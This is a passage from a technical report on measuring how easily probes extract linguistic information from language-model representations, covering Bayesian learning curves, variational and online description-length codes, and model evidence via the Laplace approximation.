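The treebanks came from Universal Dependencies and covered English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging and dependency-arc labelling, which names the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. In "they love cheese", for example, "they" is the subject of "love" and "cheese" is its object.

Pimentel and Cotterell compared BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT with two representations that ignore context: fastText and a fixed random vector for each word.

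For each task they ran 50 experiments, with dataset sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each experiment used a random probe design with zero, one or two hidden layers, 32 to 1,024 hidden units and a dropout rate of up to 0.5. At each size, every representation got the same design, so none had a better probe than the others. The published graphs are Pareto curves, which keep only the runs that no other run beat with the same number of labels or fewer. They show roughly what a well-chosen design can achieve with N labels and leave out the unlucky runs.

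### Why the curve should start at zero

Before seeing any labels, the agent has no idea how the vectors relate to the tags, so Pimentel and Cotterell wanted the representation to make no difference to its predictions. They gave the probe's weights a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. For the tag frequencies they used a Dirichlet prior with concentration 1, which amounts to one pseudo-count per tag. With no data, the two predictions agree:

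1. Without the representation, each of the |T| tags has one pseudo-count, so each gets a probability of 1/|T|.
2. With the representation, the prediction is an average over all probes, weighted by the prior. Exchanging the output weights of two tags turns one probe into another that is equally probable, so no tag can come out ahead. Each again gets 1/|T|.
3. The two cross-entropies are therefore equal, and their difference is zero.

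Given a vector of length 1 and any two tags, half of the linear probes drawn from this prior make one tag at least 14,000 times as probable as the other. The average prediction over all probes is uniform only because equally many probes favour each tag. The MAP estimate also gives a uniform prediction before there are any labels, because its weights are all zero. The average and MAP predictions start to differ with the first label.

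### What the curves showed

The result was clearest for the random vectors. Probes needed many more labels to extract information from them than from fastText, but with enough labels the random vectors came close to fastText, most visibly in English. This is expected in theory, because both representations identify only the word and so have the same mutual information with the tag. Probes learn more slowly from random vectors because the vectors don't encode which words are similar, so a probe has to learn each word's tag separately instead of generalizing from one word to another.

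In English, part-of-speech information was easier to extract from ALBERT than from BERT or RoBERTa. In the other three languages, it was about as easy to extract from multilingual BERT as from fastText. Immer and colleagues later found, using model evidence, that fastText can suit some grammatical tasks better than BERT.

Part-of-speech tagging also turned out to be harder than it had seemed. In 2020, Pimentel and other co-authors had found that simple and complex probes did about equally well on it, and had concluded that probing needed harder tasks. The new curves rose slowly enough to show that the task is hard when labels are scarce. By the end of the treebank, they had almost levelled off in English, Basque and Turkish, but the curves for arc labelling were still rising. The curves don't show whether arc labelling is harder in itself or the representations hold the relevant information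 in a less accessible form.

With few labels, the BERT-type models gave negative information about English arc labels, while fastText gave positive information. A researcher with only a handful of labels would have ranked fastText above ALBERT, which led in English once labels were plentiful. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the negative values to the probe overfitting the few examples, since the vectors have many dimensions and the prior is weak.

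### A single probe in place of the posterior

The posterior predictive of a neural probe has no exact formula, so Pimentel and Cotterell approximated it with the MAP estimate, which they found by gradient descent with weight decay. The predictions without the representation needed no approximation, because smoothed counts are the exact posterior predictive. Each point on the curve therefore compares an average over all possible tag frequencies with a single fitted probe. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, calls MAP estimation "not at all Bayesian", even though it uses a prior, because it uses only one setting of the weights.

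A fair coin shows how much this can matter. Suppose the label is A or B with equal probability, whatever the representation, and the agent has seen one label, an A. Let θ be the probability of A, with a flat prior between 0 and 1. The posterior density is then 2θ, which is highest at θ = 1. The MAP estimate predicts A with certainty, and its loss is infinite as soon as a B occurs. The posterior predictive is

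∫ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3

and its average loss is ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 = 1.085 bits, only 0.085 bits above the true entropy of 1 bit. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the next step: after two heads in a row, maximum likelihood predicts heads with certainty, while the Bayesian prediction is 3/4. It also points out that the advantage depends on the prior and need not hold for an unfair coin. If the label were always A, the MAP estimate would be exactly right.

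The probes in the experiment had a Gaussian prior on their weights, so their losses were finite. A probe with a single weight w and an input that is always 1 illustrates the effect of that prior. It predicts A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). After one label A, the four possible agents compare as follows.

| Prior | Prediction | Probability of A | Loss above 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on θ | Averaged | 0.67 | 0.085 bits |
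| Flat on θ | MAP | 1 | Infinite |
| Gaussian on w, standard deviation 10 | Averaged | 0.92 | 0.89 bits |
| Gaussian on w, standard deviation 10 | MAP | 0.97 | 1.47 bits |

The smoothed counts in the experiment correspond to the top row, and the fitted probes to the bottom. The difference between the rows is a Bayesian mutual information of −1.39 bits, for an input that carries no information. Averaging over w would reduce the deficit to 0.81 bits. So the shortcut accounts for 0.58 bits of the deficit, and the rest comes from the prior, under which most coins are heavily biased.

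Part of the negative information on arc labelling may have the same cause. Pimentel and Cotterell did not test this, since their experiments include no averaged probe for comparison, but work on neural networks in general makes it plausible. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that averaging makes the most difference when many settings of the weights fit the data, as happens when a probe with thousands of weights is trained on a few labels.

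Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied what happens far from the training data. There, a MAP-trained classifier of a very common type becomes almost certain of its answers. Averaging over the weights of the last layer alone is enough to keep its confidence below a fixed limit. For two classes, the averaged probability is approximately

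σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), m is the score from the MAP weights and v is the posterior variance of that score. The sign of the score does not change, so the chosen class and the accuracy stay the same. Only the confidence falls.

In probing, a new word can be far from the training data because it differs from the few labelled words. Suppose its vector has a component of length 1 in a direction that none of them shares. The weight in that direction keeps its prior variance, so a linear probe with a prior standard deviation of 10 has a logit variance v of at least 100. If v is 100 and the mean logit m is 4, the MAP estimate gives the preferred class a probability of 98%, while the averaged prediction gives it 65%. When the preferred class is wrong, the loss is 5.80 bits with the MAP estimate and 1.53 with averaging. If the probe is right only half the time, averaging cuts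 the mean loss from 2.91 to 1.07 bits. If it is right 90% of the time, averaging raises the mean loss slightly, from 0.60 to 0.71 bits.

Averaging therefore helps most when there are few labels, which is where the negative values appeared. Kristiadi and colleagues add their approximation to a network after training, so a repeat of the 2021 experiments could use the same fitted probes and measure how much of the negative information remains.

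### Rankings that change with N

A reversal like the one between fastText and ALBERT also occurs with images. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, a hidden layer of a small network trained on photographs, and the compressed code of a variational autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct the digits. The losses below are in nats.

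| Labels | Photograph network | Pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 31,936 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The autoencoder falls from first to last as the number of labels grows. Online coding adds up the losses along the curve, and the single total doesn't show this change in ranking. At 31,936 labels, the total was 4,898 nats for the autoencoder and 5,002 for the pixels, so the autoencoder's early lead still outweighed its higher final loss.

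A curve also separates how well a probe can eventually do from how many labels it needs to get there. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 current language models with between 32 and a million labels. They had to build their own datasets, because on many public ones the probes were near their ceiling after 32 labels or the labels ran out before performance levelled off. One task was to tell true statements from false ones that differed only in the answer. The error was 1 minus the AUROC, so chance is 0.5. For a probe that reads every layer and token, the error with N labels approximately followed

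error = F + (0.5 − F) × H / (N + H)

where F is the error that remains with unlimited labels and H is the number of labels that takes the probe halfway there from chance. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, F was about 0.18 and H was 8,200. For the largest, with 72 billion, they were about 0.06 and 240.

At 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of over 0.46 for a probe on the small model and about 0.14 for one on the large model. A researcher who stopped there might report that the small model hardly represents truth. With a million labels, a probe on the small model has an error of 0.18. The large model is still better, but much of the gap at 1,000 labels arose because the small model's probe needs more labels.

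The best probe also changes with N. On Qwen2.5-32B, a linear probe on the last token did better below about 9,100 labels, and the probe that reads every layer did better above that. Wu and Wei had predicted a crossing at 9,300 from the smaller models alone. Their curves would not reveal overconfidence, because AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the examples, and a probe can rank them well while giving probabilities that are much too extreme. Detecting the kind of negative information Pimentel and Cotterell found requires a measure such as cross-entropy.

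When one class is rare, N can be too crude a summary. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam using 1 to 10 spam emails. Including 1,750 ordinary emails, rather than a number equal to the spam emails, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the extra ordinary emails made no difference on average. On a test of whether a model was answering dishonestly, the gain likewise shrank from 0.055 to 0.007. A learning curve for a rare property therefore needs to show the number of training examples from each class.

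Small gaps between curves may also be noise. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed a way to estimate from a small pilot study how many more examples would be enough to tell two probing set-ups apart. Whitney and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over resampled datasets, eight at each size for the digits and four for part-of-speech tagging. The 2021 experiments used one randomly drawn probe design at each size. The slow rise of the random vectors is a trend across many runs, so it doesn't depend much on any one of them. The near tie between multilingual BERT and fastText is less certain, since variation between runs could hide a modest difference.

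## Variational probes: measuring the bits needed to describe the probe

A learning curve measures effort by the number of labels, while Voita and Titov measure it in bits, as the length of the message needed to transmit all the labels to someone who already has the representations. The message also has to convey the probe, so a probe that reaches high accuracy by memorising makes the message longer.

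### Sending the labels

Suppose a sender has N representations with their labels, and a receiver has the same representations without the labels. If both already have a probe with parameters w, the sender can transmit the label t of each representation r in −log₂ p(t | r, w) bits, with rounding adding at most one bit to the whole message. Training the probe to lower its cross-entropy therefore shortens the message. But the receiver can't train the probe without labels, so the sender has to transmit the probe too.

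Sending the probe's weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers would take far more bits than sending the labels without a probe. Voita and Titov's main probe has 1,024 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 45 possible output tags, which makes about 2.07 million weights, or 66 million bits. Without a probe, the sender could transmit the 950,028 training labels in 5.2 million bits, at log₂ 45 = 5.49 bits each. Voita and Titov use two codes that avoid sending 32-bit weights. The variational code sends the weights only as precisely as necessary, and the online code never sends them.

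### Why uncertain weights are cheap to send

The variational code replaces the single best w with a distribution β(w), usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. It relies on the bits-back argument, which dates to work by Hinton and van Camp in 1993.

1. The sender and receiver agree on a prior p(w) and on a grid of spacing ε for each of the m weights.
2. The sender fits β(w) to the labels and draws a grid point w from it. The draw needs random bits, and the sender takes them from some other message that has to reach the receiver anyway. It uses up −log₂(β(w)εᵐ) of them.
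3. The sender transmits w with a code based on the prior, at a cost of −log₂(p(w)εᵐ) bits.
4. The sender transmits the labels with this probe, at a cost of −log₂ p(D | w) bits.
5. The receiver now has the labels, so it can repeat the fit, obtain the same β and work out which random bits led to this w. Those bits of the other message have arrived at no extra cost, so they count as a refund.

The cost minus the refund is log₂[β(w)/p(w)] − log₂ p(D | w), in which ε has cancelled. Averaging over the sender's draws gives the codelength:

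L_var = KL(β ‖ p) + E_β[−log₂ p(D | w)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the second is the number needed to describe the labels. A weight with a wide β adds few bits because many grid points would work, and the choice among them can carry many bits of the other message.

For a Gaussian prior with variance v² and a Gaussian β with mean μ and variance σ², one weight costs

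[ln(v/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2v² − ½] / ln 2 bits

In the four-word example from the start of the report, the prior variance was 1. The first weight had a posterior mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2, so it takes 1.05 bits to describe. The second weight still had its prior distribution, so it takes 0 bits. After the researcher added 1,000 words that differed only on the second coordinate, the second weight's mean was still 0, but its variance fell to 1/1001, so it takes 4.26 bits. Ordinary training returns the same probe in both cases, but the codelength depends on how precisely the labels determine each weight.

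The codelength also has a direct relation to the evidence p(D). Bayes' rule gives p(w) p(D | w) = p(w | D) p(D), and substituting this into the definition gives

L_var = E_β[log₂ β(w) − log₂ p(w) − log₂ p(D | w)]

= E_β[log₂ β(w) − log₂ p(w | D)] − log₂ p(D)

= KL(β ‖ p(w | D)) − log₂ p(D)

Since a divergence is never negative, −L_var is a lower bound on the log evidence. Statisticians call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and maximise it to fit approximate posteriors. Finding the shortest variational code is therefore the same computation as fitting β to the posterior. If β could match the posterior exactly, the codelength would be −log₂ p(D).

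### A prior that prunes the probe

Voita and Titov used a method that Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017) developed in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* to make large networks smaller. Each weight has a Gaussian prior centered on zero, with an unknown standard deviation z that is shared by all the weights leaving the same unit. Louizos and colleagues offer two priors for z. One is log-uniform, with density proportional to 1/|z|. The other is half-Cauchy, which gives the weights a horseshoe prior. Compared with an ordinary Gaussian, both make it more probable that a weight is very close to zero or far from it, so useless units can shrink to almost nothing without requiring small weights in useful ones.

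If a unit doesn't help to predict the labels, making its z less precise reduces the bits needed to send z without increasing the bits needed to send the labels. This is why units can be pruned. With the log-uniform prior, the number of bits for z depends only on α, the variance of z under β divided by its squared mean. By the approximation that Louizos and colleagues use, z takes about 4.2 bits when α is 0.01, 0.6 bits when it is 1 and 0.007 bits when it is 100. The weights attached to the unit can also return to their prior, so that they take no bits to send. After training, the researcher deletes every unit whose α exceeds a threshold.

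The log-uniform density does not integrate to one, so it determines the codelength of a probe only up to a constant. This constant cancels when a researcher subtracts the codelengths of two representations that started from the same probe, but not when they take a ratio. The half-Cauchy prior avoids this problem because it integrates to one.

### The online code and the evidence

The online code transmits the labels in blocks. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the dataset, and each later block roughly doubles the amount sent so far. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, at 5.49 bits per label for 45 tags. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block, with the same random seed, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until the whole dataset has been sent. The receiver then has all the labels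 and can train the final probe without receiving any of its weights.

With exact Bayesian prediction and one label at a time, this total would equal the negative log evidence. By the chain rule of probability,

p(D) = p(t₁ | r₁) × p(t₂ | r₂, D₁) × … × p(t_N | r_N, D_{N−1})

where D_n is the first n labelled examples. Each factor is a posterior predictive probability, so taking logarithms gives

−log₂ p(D) = Σₙ −log₂ p(tₙ | rₙ, D_{n−1})

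For example, take a coin with a flat prior on its probability θ of landing on A, and the sequence A, A, B. The successive predictions are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, and their product is 1/12. Averaging the sequence's probability over the prior also gives ∫θ²(1 − θ) dθ = 1/12, so the sequence takes 3.58 bits to encode. The order doesn't change the product. For B, A, A, the predictions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which also multiply to 1/12.

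*A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020) credits this reading of the evidence to the statistician Philip Dawid, who described it in 1984. The model with the highest evidence is the one that best predicted the data as they arrived. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) concludes that a model that predicts well after only a few examples has higher evidence.

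Both codes therefore approximate the negative log evidence. The variational code has an explicit prior, and its length can never be less than the negative log evidence under that prior. In practice, the online code has no explicit prior. It trains single probes by gradient descent and does not update them within a block. Its length can be above or below the negative log evidence and can change with the order of the labels.

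An online code also gives an estimate of how many bits it takes to describe the probe. Voita and Titov subtract the final probe's loss on all the labels from the total code length, and attribute the remainder to the probe. This was long only an intuition, since every bit of the message encodes a label. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has now proved part of it. If the trained network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected remainder is an upper bound on the description length of its parameters, under the distribution that the training procedure induces. Probes often don't meet this condition. For example, ELMo's input layer gives "love" the same vector as a noun and as a verb, so no probe can fit all of its real tags.

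### Real and random tags on ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on control tasks, where each word type has a random tag. The accuracies below are for the standard probe, the codelengths are in kilobits, and the last column gives the numbers of inputs and hidden units left after pruning, from a starting size of 1,024-1,000-1,000.

| ELMo layer and tags | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code | Pruned probe |
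|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, real | 93.7% | 163 | 173 | 406-33-49 |
| Layer 0, random | 96.3% | 267 | 302 | 427-214-137 |
| Layer 1, real | 97.5% | 85 | 96 | 664-55-35 |
| Layer 1, random | 91.9% | 470 | 515 | 824-272-260 |
| Layer 2, real | 97.3% | 103 | 115 | 750-75-41 |
| Layer 2, random | 89.4% | 612 | 717 | 815-308-481 |

On layer 0, the input layer, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the variational code for the random tags is 64% longer because it has to specify the tag of every word type separately, without the patterns across words that real tags follow. On layer 1, the code for the random tags is more than five times as long as the code for the real ones.

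The extra bits go to describing a larger probe. After pruning, the layer 1 probe keeps about 40,000 weights for real tags and about 307,000 for random tags. The ratio is also close to seven on the other two layers. Hewitt and Liang had to shrink their probe by hand to separate the two tasks, but here the prior shrinks it during training.

A probe trained on random labels can still be small. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, gave each image in a set of handwritten digits its own random label. When they trained a network with the variational code, the codelength settled at that of uniform guessing, and the weights held no information. Memorising the labels could not shorten the code because each label applied to only one image. In a control task, a word keeps the same tag every time it occurs, so sending the tag once, in the weights, and reusing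 it can shorten the code.

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe designs, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten designs, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. The length of the variational code for real tags varied little across designs, from 159 to 163 kilobits on layer 0, 82 to 85 on layer 1, and 99 to 103 on layer 2. The code length for random tags varied much more. On layer 2 it ranged from 611 to 875 kilobits, and the code was longest for the smallest single-layer probe, which has little room to memorise.

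Changing the random seed had a similar effect on accuracy. Layer 1 scored higher than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% to 97.48%). The layers' codelengths, however, stayed well apart over five seeds. The seeds affect only the training of the probe, so a different set of labelled sentences might still change the ranking.

### Trained and untrained networks

For the other kind of baseline, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's input layer and replaced all the weights above it with random matrices. They used seven tasks in which the probe receives one or two spans of a sentence. These include naming the type of a phrase, labelling semantic roles (who did what to whom) and resolving coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). Each cell below gives the trained network's result first and the untrained network's second.

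| Task and layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, layer 1 | 97.8 / 95.7 | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 |
| Phrase types, layer 1 | 86.4 / 77.6 | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 |
| Semantic roles, layer 2 | 90.2 / 84.5 | 272 / 306 | 245 / 363 |
| Coreference, layer 1 | 92.9 / 90.7 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 51 / 65 |
| Coreference, layer 2 | 92.2 / 90.4 | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |
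| Relations between nouns, layer 2 | 77.0 / 68.9 | 8.4 / 9.7 | 8.6 / 11.7 |

Even the untrained layers have much shorter codes than the input layer, whose variational code for part of speech takes 483 kilobits. Their random mixing adds information about the neighbouring words, and training makes that information easier to use. The trained network usually has a shorter code than the untrained one, and its advantage is larger with the online code than with the variational code in all fourteen comparisons (seven tasks on two layers).

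Coreference on layer 2 is the exception. The variational code is 2.5 kilobits longer for the trained network than for the untrained one, even though the trained network has higher accuracy and a shorter online code. After pruning, the variational probe reached 90.3% accuracy on the trained layer, almost two points below the standard probe, and 90.5% on the untrained layer, where the standard probe reached 90.4%. So the standard probe extracted information from the trained layer that the variational probe did not. The cause could be the prior, the shape of β or the optimisation, and the experiment does not separate them.

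The two codes also rank the layers differently. For named entities (people, places and so on), the variational code is 27 kilobits on layer 1 and 30 on layer 2, while the online code is 27 on layer 1 and 26 on layer 2. For relations between nouns, the variational code is again shorter on layer 1 and the online code on layer 2. Accuracy is higher on layer 2 in both tasks, but this is weak support for the online result because accuracy and the online code both use the same standard probe.

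### How loose is the bound?

The variational codelength exceeds the negative log evidence by KL(β ‖ p(w | D)), the divergence of the approximate posterior β from the true posterior. The difference between two representations' codelengths is therefore the difference in their negative log evidence plus the difference in their KL terms. The method does not ensure that the KL terms are equal, so they can change which representation ranks higher.

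A linear probe shows how they can differ. Take s² = v² = 1 and 100 labelled words whose vectors all have length 1 and lie on a single line. If the line runs along one of the coordinates, the posterior treats the weights as independent, an independent Gaussian β matches it exactly, and the excess is zero. Now rotate the vectors so that the line runs diagonally. The prior looks the same from every direction, so the evidence doesn't change, and neither do the exact Bayesian predictions. But the posterior now makes the weights depend on one another, and β cannot follow. With posterior precision matrix Λ = Σ⁻¹, the excess is

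½ [Σᵢ ln Λᵢᵢ − ln det Λ] / ln 2 bits

For two coordinates, this comes to 2.3 bits. If the line runs equally through 1,000 coordinates, it comes to 65 bits, for a set of only 100 labels. A representation that spreads a property over many coordinates can therefore get a longer variational code than one that keeps it in a single coordinate, even when the evidence is the same for both. (With a sparsity prior, rotation changes the evidence too, because the prior itself favours some directions.)

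Blier and Ollivier found that variational codes were much longer than online codes on image classification. Encoding the 60,000 labels of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST takes 199 kilobits with uniform guessing. Their best online code took 4.1 kilobits, and their best variational code took 22.2 or 24.1 kilobits (they report both figures). For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, the online code took 45.3 kilobits and the variational code took 89.0. The networks with the shortest variational codes were also small and rather inaccurate.

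Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimisation may have been imperfect, that the independent Gaussians may have been too crude, or that even the exact evidence may give a longer code than online learning does. They tried several Gaussian priors with similar results, so they doubt that the prior was the main cause.

Voita and Titov did not find such a gap. In their control-task experiment, they found that the online codes were 6% to 17% longer than the variational ones, and they speculate that their choice of variational method explains the difference from the earlier results. A probe is also a much easier case than an image classifier, because the frozen network has already done most of the processing. The close agreement makes a very loose bound less likely, but it doesn't show that either code is close to the evidence. The two codes have different priors, one explicit and one implied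 by the training procedure, so their lengths need not converge to the same number.

The online code also has a weakness, which Blier and Ollivier call the catch-up phenomenon. A large network may predict the first blocks worse than uniform guessing would, and the total code length then takes a long time to recover. One of their networks beat uniform guessing on new photographs after 1,000 examples, but its total code length fell below that of uniform guessing only after 5,000. This phenomenon probably also inflates the online codes for Voita and Titov's smallest dataset, relations between nouns. It has 6,851 labels in 19 classes, so the first probe trained on about seven examples. The online code on the input layer took 15.9 kilobits, compared with 11.5 for the variational code.

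### The same model, written in two ways

Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, measured how much a variational bound can change when the model stays the same. The paper examines a method in which a language model writes several candidate statistical models and software weights each by an exponentiated bound on its evidence. The main test is a textbook model of eight schools whose effects share a mean μ and spread τ. A program can draw each effect directly from a Gaussian with that mean and spread, or it can draw a standard Gaussian number, multiply it by τ and add μ. Both versions define the same distribution.

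Both programs have a negative log evidence of 45.2 bits. With independent Gaussians for β, the bound was 48.2 bits for the direct version and 45.6 for the other, so the second program received about six times the weight of the first. With 64 groups instead of eight, the factor rose to 32. Allowing β to represent correlations between the parameters reduced the factors to 1.9 for eight groups and 8.9 for 64. Xu also found that the order reversed for some kinds of data, so neither way of writing the program is always better. A model with lower evidence can therefore outrank one with higher evidence if the better model has a looser bound.

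Xu tested hierarchical statistical models, not probes, but the prior in Voita and Titov's probes is hierarchical in the same way because each weight is a shared scale z times a Gaussian variable. Louizos and colleagues' β corresponds to the version that draws the two factors separately. A probe with the same prior but a β fitted directly to the weights could give a different codelength.

A discrepancy of a few bits would not matter in a codelength of many kilobits, but a probe has far more parameters than Xu's models. The codelengths for ELMo's layers 1 and 2 differ by 18 kilobits, which is less than half a bit for each weight that survived pruning. Excesses of that size are conceivable, so the margin alone does not guarantee the ranking. The online code provides better support because it does not use β and still gives the same layer the shorter codelength, by 19 kilobits. The factor of two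 between the input layer and layer 1 is even more reliable, as is the larger factor between real and random tags on layers 1 and 2.

The 2.5-kilobit difference for coreference has no such support, so it does not show that an untrained network encodes coreference better. The layer rankings for named entities and noun relations are also unresolved. A researcher who reports only one code could not notice any of these cases.

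### Which code researchers choose

Recent probing studies mostly report the online code alone. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to test how models of word formation encode speech-sound features. To compare languages with datasets of different sizes, it divides the uniform codelength by the online codelength and reports the ratio as a compression score. The uniform codelength ignores how common each label is, so a very uneven set of labels gives a high score even if the representation contributes nothing. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) also uses the online code, because accuracy depends too much on the probe's settings.

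*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the method to Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. The paper updates one probe as labels arrive instead of retraining from scratch, and mixes in some of the older examples. It also runs control tasks with random labels, on which a good probe should achieve no compression.

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) rejected the variational code because it depends strongly on the prior and on the form of β, and because Blier and Ollivier had found its bounds to be loose. Their probe takes the importance scores that an explanation method assigns to words in a prompt and predicts whether the language model answered from the prompt or from memory. They average the codelength over ten random orders of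 the data. Exact Bayesian prediction would make this averaging unnecessary, since the evidence is the same in every order.

The online code is also easier to run because it needs only about ten ordinary training runs and no Bayesian layers. But it doesn't produce a distribution over weights, so the researcher can't use one to prune the probe or to see which weights remain uncertain after training.

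Researchers outside probing also separate the bits needed to describe the labels from the bits needed to describe the model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates the bits for the model as the area between the learning curve and the final model's loss. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses a similar difference to study whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a language model already had or teaches it a new one. This difference approaches surplus description length as the amount of data grows.

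*Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) uses the variational code to measure the complexity of neural networks when inferring which of two variables causes the other. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops a theory of such codes for transformers and tries to remove the choice of prior, which it describes as "seemingly arbitrary." Voita and Titov's codelengths also involve such a choice. They borrowed a prior designed to make networks small, so a representation that needs many units gets a longer codelength.

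## Model evidence: comparing representations by averaging over probes

Voita and Titov use two codes that approximate the negative log evidence, and they compare representations using the same probe design for all of them. Immer and colleagues use the evidence itself and allow the design to differ between representations. For each representation, they look for the probe and prior that make the observed labels most probable, then rank the representations by that probability.

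### Why neither the simplest nor the most flexible probe wins

Let R be a representation, such as BERT's, and let P be a probe specification, meaning an architecture together with a prior over its parameters. A linear probe with a particular strength of weight decay is one specification. If R gives N words the vectors r₁, …, r_N, and **t** is the list of their labels, the evidence for the pair (R, P) is

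p(**t** | R, P) = ∫ p(**t** | r₁, …, r_N, w) p(w | P) dw

One could estimate the evidence by drawing many probes at random from the prior, computing the probability that each gives to the whole list of labels, and averaging these probabilities. Immer and colleagues write the integral over the probe's outputs instead of its weights, so that it also covers probes without weights. They add a second integral for representations that are themselves random. BERT and fastText don't need this second integral because they always give the same vector for the same input.

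The probabilities that a pair assigns to all possible lists of labels add up to one, so a pair that spreads probability over many lists can't assign a high probability to any of them. The table gives an example with eight words, four of them nouns, and a representation whose single coordinate is +1 for the nouns and −1 for the other words. It compares three families of probes, each with a flat prior on every probability it has to learn. In the last column, the coordinate is instead unrelated to the labels, so two of the four words at +1 are nouns, as are two of the four at −1.

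| Probe family | Evidence, useful coordinate | Evidence, unrelated coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| One noun probability for all words | 1/630 | 1/630 |
| One for each value of the coordinate | 1/25 | 1/900 |
| One for each word | 1/256 | 1/256 |

With the useful coordinate, a family of probes that uses a single noun probability θ for every word has evidence ∫θ⁴(1 − θ)⁴ dθ = 1/630. This family is too simple, because none of its probes can separate the nouns from the other words. With a separate probability for each value of the coordinate, the evidence is (∫θ⁴ dθ)² = 1/25. A separate probability for each word also allows a perfect fit, but it does so for any of the 256 possible lists of labels, so the evidence for each list is only 1/256.

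Immer and colleagues define the inductive bias of a representation as its highest log evidence over a set of probe specifications:

max over P of log p(**t** | R, P)

In the example this is −4.64 bits for the useful coordinate and −8 bits for the unrelated one. "Inductive bias" usually means the assumptions that lead a learner towards some solutions before it sees any data. Immer and colleagues apply the term to representations because a good representation lets a probe learn a task from fewer labels.

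### Training the probe and the prior together

For a classifier, the evidence integral has no exact formula. David MacKay proposed in 1992 to estimate it for neural networks with the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on the fitted weights:

1. Train the probe in the usual way to find the MAP weights w\*, which maximise ln p(D | w) + ln p(w).
2. Near w\*, approximate that sum by its value at w\* minus ½(w − w\*)ᵀH(w − w\*). The matrix H contains the second derivatives with their signs reversed, so it measures how sharply the sum falls away from the peak.
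3. The exponential of this approximation has the shape of a Gaussian, whose integral is known. For k weights, the result is

ln p(D) ≈ ln p(D | w\*) + ln p(w\*) + (k/2) ln 2π − ½ ln det H

The first term measures how well the fitted probe predicts its training labels. The second is the log prior density at the fitted weights, which is low if they are far from where the prior is concentrated. The last two terms together give the log volume of the posterior peak. If only a narrow range of weights fits the labels, this volume is small, which lowers the evidence.

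With a Gaussian prior of precision δ (one divided by the variance), the constants cancel:

ln p(D) ≈ ln p(D | w\*) − ½ δ w\*ᵀw\* − ½ Σᵢ ln(1 + hᵢ/δ)

Here hᵢ measures how strongly the labels constrain the i-th direction in the space of weights. An unconstrained direction has hᵢ = 0 and adds nothing, so having many weights doesn't by itself lower a probe's evidence.

The four-word linear example from the start of the report shows the size of each term, and the formula is exact there because the posterior is Gaussian. With a prior variance of 1, the fitted weight of 0.8 lowers the log evidence by 0.08 nats for its errors, 0.32 for its size and 0.80 for the narrowing from prior to posterior. The log evidence also includes a constant for the noise. The second weight doesn't lower it at all, because the four words give no information about that weight.

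The evidence also indicates how wide the prior should be. In this example it is highest at a prior variance of 0.75. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, showed how to find such values during training, even for large networks. Applied to probes, the procedure is:

1. Train the probe for one pass through the data with the current prior precisions.
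2. Compute the Laplace estimate of the evidence at the current weights.
3. Adjust the precisions by 100 gradient steps that increase this estimate.
4. Repeat for 500 passes.
5. Do the same for each architecture and keep the one with the highest final evidence.

Each weight matrix and each bias vector has its own precision. H would be too large to store for a network with many weights, so the method replaces it with a Gauss–Newton approximation, which needs only first derivatives of the probe's outputs. A Kronecker factorisation then reduces each layer's part of this approximation to two small matrices. The formula also assumes that the weights have reached their optimum, which isn't true in the early passes.

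Immer and colleagues used the software that accompanies *Laplace Redux* (2021). *laplax* (2025) describes a newer library that also supports this way of choosing hyperparameters. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses the same formula to set the width of a prior when evaluating language models.

### A separate precision for every weight

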